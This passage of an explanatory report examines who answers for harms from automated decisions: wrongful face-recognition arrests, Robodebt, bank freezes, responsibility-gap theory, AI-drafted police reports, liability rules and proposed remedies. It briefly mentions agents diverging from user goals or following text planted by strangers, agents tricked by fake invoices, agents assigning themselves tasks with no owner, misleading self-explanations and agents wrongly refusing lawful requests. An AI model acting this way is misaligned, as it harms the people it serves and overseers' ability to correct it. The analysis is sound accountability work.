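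The cases also differ in whether more review would have helped. In Fargo and St. Louis, officers made the arrest decisions, so a law requiring a human decision would have changed nothing. Requiring evidence independent of the face match, as Detroit agreed to do, would have been much more likely to prevent the arrests. Bank of America could have avoided much of the harm by keeping its existing investigations. In Australia, checking pay records case by case would have exposed the averaging error, but it would also have shown that the scheme could not run at the planned speed.

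### What the failures can't show

These cases don't show how often thin review leads to harm, because courts and newspapers deal with failures and seldom report a match that an officer checked and discarded. Nobody has counted the arrests made after a face match. About a dozen are known to have been wrongful, which would be 6% of 200 arrests but only 0.12% of 10,000. Clearview told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its software, which suggests a large number of searches. But the Post reported that only seven states explicitly required disclosure of the technology's use, so some people may have gone to jail without learning that a face match had led police to them.

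Facial recognition has also worked well when investigators treated a match as a lead. Federal agents investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol backed up their matches with phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. The detectives in the Gatlin case used the same kind of tool but skipped that work.

Most of the financial and welfare cases provide little evidence about modern AI, because MiDAS, Robodebt and Bank of America's filter applied fairly simple rules, and Knight's server ran obsolete code. A current general-purpose model might have avoided some of these errors, since it could read a payslip or detect that a worker had been laid off halfway through the quarter. But it could also fabricate facts, such as a football match that never took place, which a simple rule would not do.

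One advantage of simple rules is that their errors are easier to correct together. Robodebt used the same faulty calculation on everyone, so when the government conceded that the calculation was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and refund them together. An agent that weighs each file separately might freeze one account because of an odd address and another because of a misread letter. Investigators who proved the first freeze wrong would learn little about the second, and each customer might have to challenge their own freeze separately.

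## Who answers for a decision that no person made

A customer who proves that his bank wrongly froze his account may want an explanation, some consequence for whoever was at fault, and compensation. People use "accountability" for all three, but an institution can provide one without the others. Bank of America compensated its cardholders without admitting wrongdoing. Fargo's police chief explained what his detectives got wrong, but the city is still fighting Angela Lipps's claim for damages.

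Removing human review affects these three kinds of accountability differently. Payment changes least, because a bank that sends a customer's money to the wrong place usually owes it back whether a clerk or an AI agent made the mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Blame changes most, because it normally requires someone who knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have prevented it. If nobody reviewed the decision, there may be no such person. Explanations could get better or worse. A good log might show why an account was frozen, which an analyst who approved the freeze without reading the file can't explain. But the log can't show the customer that anyone considered his side.

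Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, draw similar distinctions and add "active responsibility", the duty of the people who design, manage and use a system to recognize the harm it could do and try to prevent it. They warn that these people will have less reason to be careful if they can routinely escape blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. On this view, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so the operator answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their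 house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine can change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

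Matthias considers a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. He rejects the idea of making a person responsible by having them check every decision, because nobody would need the machine if an expert could check each result. This argument is weaker for a bank, which could hire more analysts and often chooses automation because it costs less.

Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but they can still be hard to predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the responsibility gap to them. An agent may depart from its instructions because of an error, goals that differ from its user's, or text that a stranger planted for it to read. The developer, the deploying company and the user each have only partial control over the agent. The agent can't take the blame either, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

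### Answering for the choice to deploy

Somebody chose to let an agent freeze accounts, even if nobody chose to freeze the roofer's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behavior. *The risks of autonomous machines* denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. It sees the real problem as machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

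Suppose a bank's head of fraud tests an agent, finds one account freeze in 1,000 is wrong, and arranges for staff to review every freeze within an hour. She knows the agent will harm some customers, but so would a department of human analysts. If the agent then wrongly freezes the roofer's account, it is hard to say what she did wrong. If she had skipped the tests or ignored a rise in complaints, she would deserve blame even though she had never heard of the roofer. Blaming whoever deployed the agent therefore makes sense when they were careless, but it leaves some harms that are nobody's fault.

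Some philosophers accept that sometimes no one is to blame for an AI's decision, just as people accept that no one is to blame when a bridge collapses despite every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable. But they worry about who decides which precautions are reasonable, since engineers might honestly set a standard that the public would reject.

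It must also be possible to find whoever deployed the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while it continues to operate, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. A bank or police department that deploys an agent is easy to find, but the owner of an agent that tricks a bank may not be.

Blame also comes too late to restrain the agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that an organization must turn its legal responsibility into limits on what its agent can do before the agent acts. This can be difficult in a large company. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), people who manage AI risks say they fear agents that keep giving themselves new tasks and have no clear human owner to shut them down.

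### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for keeping people responsible for what a machine does. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons but intended them to apply more widely.

Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. One image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud-detection agent could make a similar mistake if it froze accounts because their owners had recently changed address. The bank could test for this by changing the address in a set of old cases and leaving the evidence of fraud the same. If the agent's decisions changed, it would be failing the tracking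 condition, even if its overall record was good.

The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and why others might hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be involved at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

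These conditions don't require a person to approve each decision, and rubber-stamping wouldn't meet them. Even a senior executive could fail the tracing condition. Martin Dowdall, a lawyer quoted in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), doubts that the average banker understands what these systems take into account.

Meeting both conditions can make it clear whom to blame, but it doesn't make a system good. A bank could fully understand an agent that does exactly what its managers want, even if they want it to make complaining as difficult as possible.

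### What an officer swears to

An American police officer who wants an arrest warrant swears to the facts in the application before a judge, usually without the suspect present, but need not have witnessed those facts. The Law Enforcement Action Partnership, a group of current and former police officers, prosecutors and others, objects to this in a Supreme Court brief. It argues that an officer now only has to swear that someone else relayed the facts, which leaves the judge to assess a witness who isn't there (LEAP, 2026). If AI supplied the facts, the judge can't call their source as a witness at all. In *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, the National Center for State Courts tells judges that such evidence needs rigorous assessment even when a decision is urgent.

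The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware* lets a defendant challenge a warrant if the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the application would not show probable cause without the false statement. Many courts treat misleading omissions similarly, but an honest mistake isn't enough. If an AI draft contains a false claim that the suspect held a knife and the officer believes it, the warrant may survive because nobody lied. Courts could reduce this problem by treating it as reckless to swear to an AI draft without comparing it with the available video.

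In warrant applications, omissions may be a bigger danger than false statements. After a 93% facial recognition match, police suspected Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026), a proposed new complaint in Dillon's lawsuit alleges that other facial recognition results contradicted the match, that a search of license plate readers found no trace of his vehicles, and that the judge who signed the warrant never saw these results. In an Ohio case, NACDL (2026), an association of defense lawyers, similarly argues that a detective's warrant application left out important facts and presented an inference as a fact.

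In both cases a lawyer can ask what the detective knew. If an agent ran 40 searches and put only the three most incriminating results in the file, the detective might not know about the other 37 and so could truthfully deny hiding them. Requiring every application to list all the searches would help more than requiring a human to sign it.

Judges can also refuse to rely on a report that AI helped write. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Shirley Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to prepare the report. The disclosure affected the outcome of that hearing, but releasing everyone whose report involved AI would also free people despite sound evidence against them.

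### Questions for the officer in court

A defense lawyer can cross-examine the officer but not the software. The lawyer could usefully ask what the officer remembered before reading the draft, which sentences the officer changed, and whether the officer watched the video. In a case built on database searches, the lawyer could ask who chose the search terms and what the software left out. The answers are easier to check if the department kept the first draft and the search records.

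The lawyer first has to know that AI was involved. The magazine Criminal Legal News reports that officers who use Draft One must acknowledge that AI generated the report, but that the acknowledgment doesn't have to appear in the version used in court. An officer could then repeat the software's error under oath as if it were their own memory.

The problem is particularly serious when an officer has used force, because courts judge it partly from the officer's perspective at the time. Ian Adams, the former officer who studied AI-drafted reports, told Fortune (2025) that a report on the use of force needs the officer's own thoughts. He said that asking AI to supply them is "begging it to make up facts".

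AI can also change the evidence an officer looks at. Criminal Legal News reports that a court excluded an AI-enhanced video after hearing testimony that the software had removed information from the original frames and added new details. If an officer identifies a suspect from an enhanced image, the defense can ask whether the feature the officer relied on is visible in the original.

### Suing officers, cities and vendors

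Americans can sue police officers who violate their constitutional rights, but qualified immunity protects an officer unless the right was clearly established at the time. New technology could help officers because they can argue that no earlier case warned them. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky rejected qualified immunity, at least for now, in a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police in Florence had arrested him for check fraud after a facial recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank.

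According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective can still contest the facts, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But if more judges agree, officers will find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

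Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, they aren't liable just because they employ the officer. The person suing must show that the city's own policy, custom or badly deficient training caused the violation. In Dillon's case, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names the city of Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff of Jacksonville in his official capacity, as well as two individuals.

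These rules can leave a victim without compensation even when a person made the decision. Florence's policy treats a face match only as a lead. A city with such a policy can argue that its detective violated it, while the detective claims immunity. If both succeed, neither pays. If a city let software act alone, there would be no officer to sue, but using it that way would clearly be the city's own policy. Removing the officer might therefore make the city easier to sue, although the victim would still have to prove that the policy caused the violation.

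Some police rules provide for punishing violations but not for compensating the people harmed. A policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that breaking its facial recognition rules can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Such a clause can't block a federal suit over an unconstitutional arrest, but it discourages claims based on the broken rule.

The software vendor is harder still to hold liable. Software contracts commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy, require the customer to verify results and limit what the vendor must pay, often to about a year's fees. The arrested person never signed the contract, so these terms don't necessarily bind him. But he would need a legal basis for his claim other than the contract, and he would have to show that the software caused the arrest. The vendor would argue that the officer's decision caused it. That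 defense would be weaker if the vendor had sold a system designed to act without an officer.

### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain tries to hold bank executives personally accountable for their banks' failures. Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

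In 2023, regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 under the regime. A botched move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked customers out of their accounts, and the regulators found that he had not done enough to make sure the bank's supplier was ready. They could hold him responsible without showing that he had written the faulty software or approved any individual transaction.

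The same reasoning would apply to AI agents. Jessica Rusu, the Financial Conduct Authority's chief data officer, told Reuters in December 2025 that the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. It would also apply the consumer duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

If an agent froze the wrong account, an executive would have a strong defense if they had tested the agent, limited its permissions and responded to early complaints, but not if they had let the supplier choose the tests. The regime therefore gives legal force to the argument about the choice to deploy, though regulators decide what counts as reasonable. Fines don't compensate customers, who have to rely on separate rules for that. The United States has no close equivalent to this regime.

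### Reasons for refusing a loan

American law protects the right to an explanation more directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low isn't enough. The duty applies whether a loan officer or software made the decision, even if the software's model is hard to explain.

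The reasons given for a refusal must be the ones that actually led to it, which is difficult to ensure with a general-purpose model. Suppose an agent refuses a loan and writes that the applicant has too much debt. The lender could check that explanation by rerunning the application with one fact changed, as the bank could with the roofer's bill of sale. The agent might still usually refuse the loan when the debt is removed, but usually approve it when a letter about seasonal work is removed. A notice that blamed debt would then be misleading, even if the agent's explanation sounded sensible.

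A loan officer could also give a false reason, and nobody could rerun the officer's decision. A lender that runs such tests might therefore give better reasons than it did before it automated. However, the law covers credit but not account freezes, so it gives the roofer no right to an explanation from his bank.

### Who loses money when an agent pays wrongly

If a bank's own agent sends a customer's money to the wrong person, the bank normally has to refund the customer, because the customer never authorized the payment. British rules generally require a refund by the end of the next business day. In the United States, federal rules protect consumers from most unauthorized electronic transfers and require banks to investigate reported errors. The bank can try to recover the money from the recipient or from the agent's supplier, but the customer doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

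It is less clear who pays when the customer's agent makes the mistake. Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her bank account and asks it to pay a $940 repair bill, but it sends $9,400. American rules usually treat a transfer as authorized if the customer gave someone else access to the account, even if that person exceeded their instructions, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Those rules were written with people in mind, but if a court applied them to an AI agent, she would have to ask the recipient for the money back or try to sue the assistant's developer, whose terms probably limit what it owes.

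A fraudster might instead trick the assistant with a fake invoice. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules are written for cases in which the fraudster deceived a person. It would make little sense to deny reimbursement to customers whose software was deceived, but banks could argue that the wording excludes them.

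Broad permission given in advance makes disputes more likely. Lloyds told Reuters that it might one day automatically invest customers' savings in tax-free accounts if they agree beforehand. A customer who agrees in January could find in June that the money she needs for rent is tied up, and the bank could reply that she consented. Before deploying an agent, banks therefore need to settle the limits of its authority, the consequences of its errors and who can intervene, as Cao (2026) recommends in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*. A payment limit that the customer sets would help show what she had authorized.

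### Four remedies

The main proposals for closing these gaps serve different kinds of accountability, and none depends on a person reviewing every decision.

| Remedy | Explanation | Blame | Payment | Human reviewer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named responsible person | Gives people someone to ask | Yes | Not by itself | No, but the person needs power over the system |
| Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed | Yes | Helps to show who was at fault | Helps to prove a claim | Only after a complaint or in an audit |
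| Strict liability or insurance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agents that refuse unlawful acts | Only if they record why they refused | No | No, but may prevent the harm | Only to deal with refusals and hard cases |

Naming a responsible person works only if that person can delay a launch, pay for tests and shut the agent down. Without those powers, even a senior person becomes a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they could do little to prevent.

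Records can show what an agent did but not who should have stopped it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) explains that before deployment, people must also decide and write down who has authority over the agent and which harms they should foresee. The log might show that the bank's agent never asked the roofer about the $9,400, but only a document written before deployment could show whether the head of fraud was responsible for making sure it asked.

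Strict liability means paying for harm without anyone having to prove fault. It would suit wrongful freezes, where the bank otherwise has little to lose. The earlier assumptions were a 1% error rate and a $5 check that catches half the errors. If the bank loses only $50 in staff time on each wrongful freeze, a check saves it an average of 25 cents, so it won't run one. If it also had to pay $1,500 for the harm to a customer whose rent bounced, the same check would save about $7.75. The bank would then have a financial reason to review freezes on accounts that pay rent, even if no law required it.

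The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 8, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But it covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data, so it would rarely help someone who lost only wages or a rental home because of a frozen account. Insurance could ensure that money is available for claims, but insurers need data on losses to set a sensible price, and banks seldom publish figures on wrongful freezes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that wealthy companies may pay damages and carry on, and that liability does nothing about risky behavior until someone can prove harm.

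*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing agents to refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might hurt the person they serve. Current models can read and reason about laws, so developers wouldn't have to translate each law into code. The law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights. In high-stakes uses, an organization might have to prove that its agent follows the law before deploying it. Agents wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly, and could take some legal risks when the law is unclear.

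Its case is strongest for government, where immunity often weakens the threat of a lawsuit. An agent that refused to prepare a warrant application based only on a face match could have protected Osorio before he needed to sue anyone. Police would also need someone to hear an officer's objection when an agent wrongly refused a lawful request.

But an agent can follow the law and still act on a false belief. A bank may lawfully freeze money that it reasonably suspects came from fraud, so the agent that froze the roofer's account would have had no reason to refuse.
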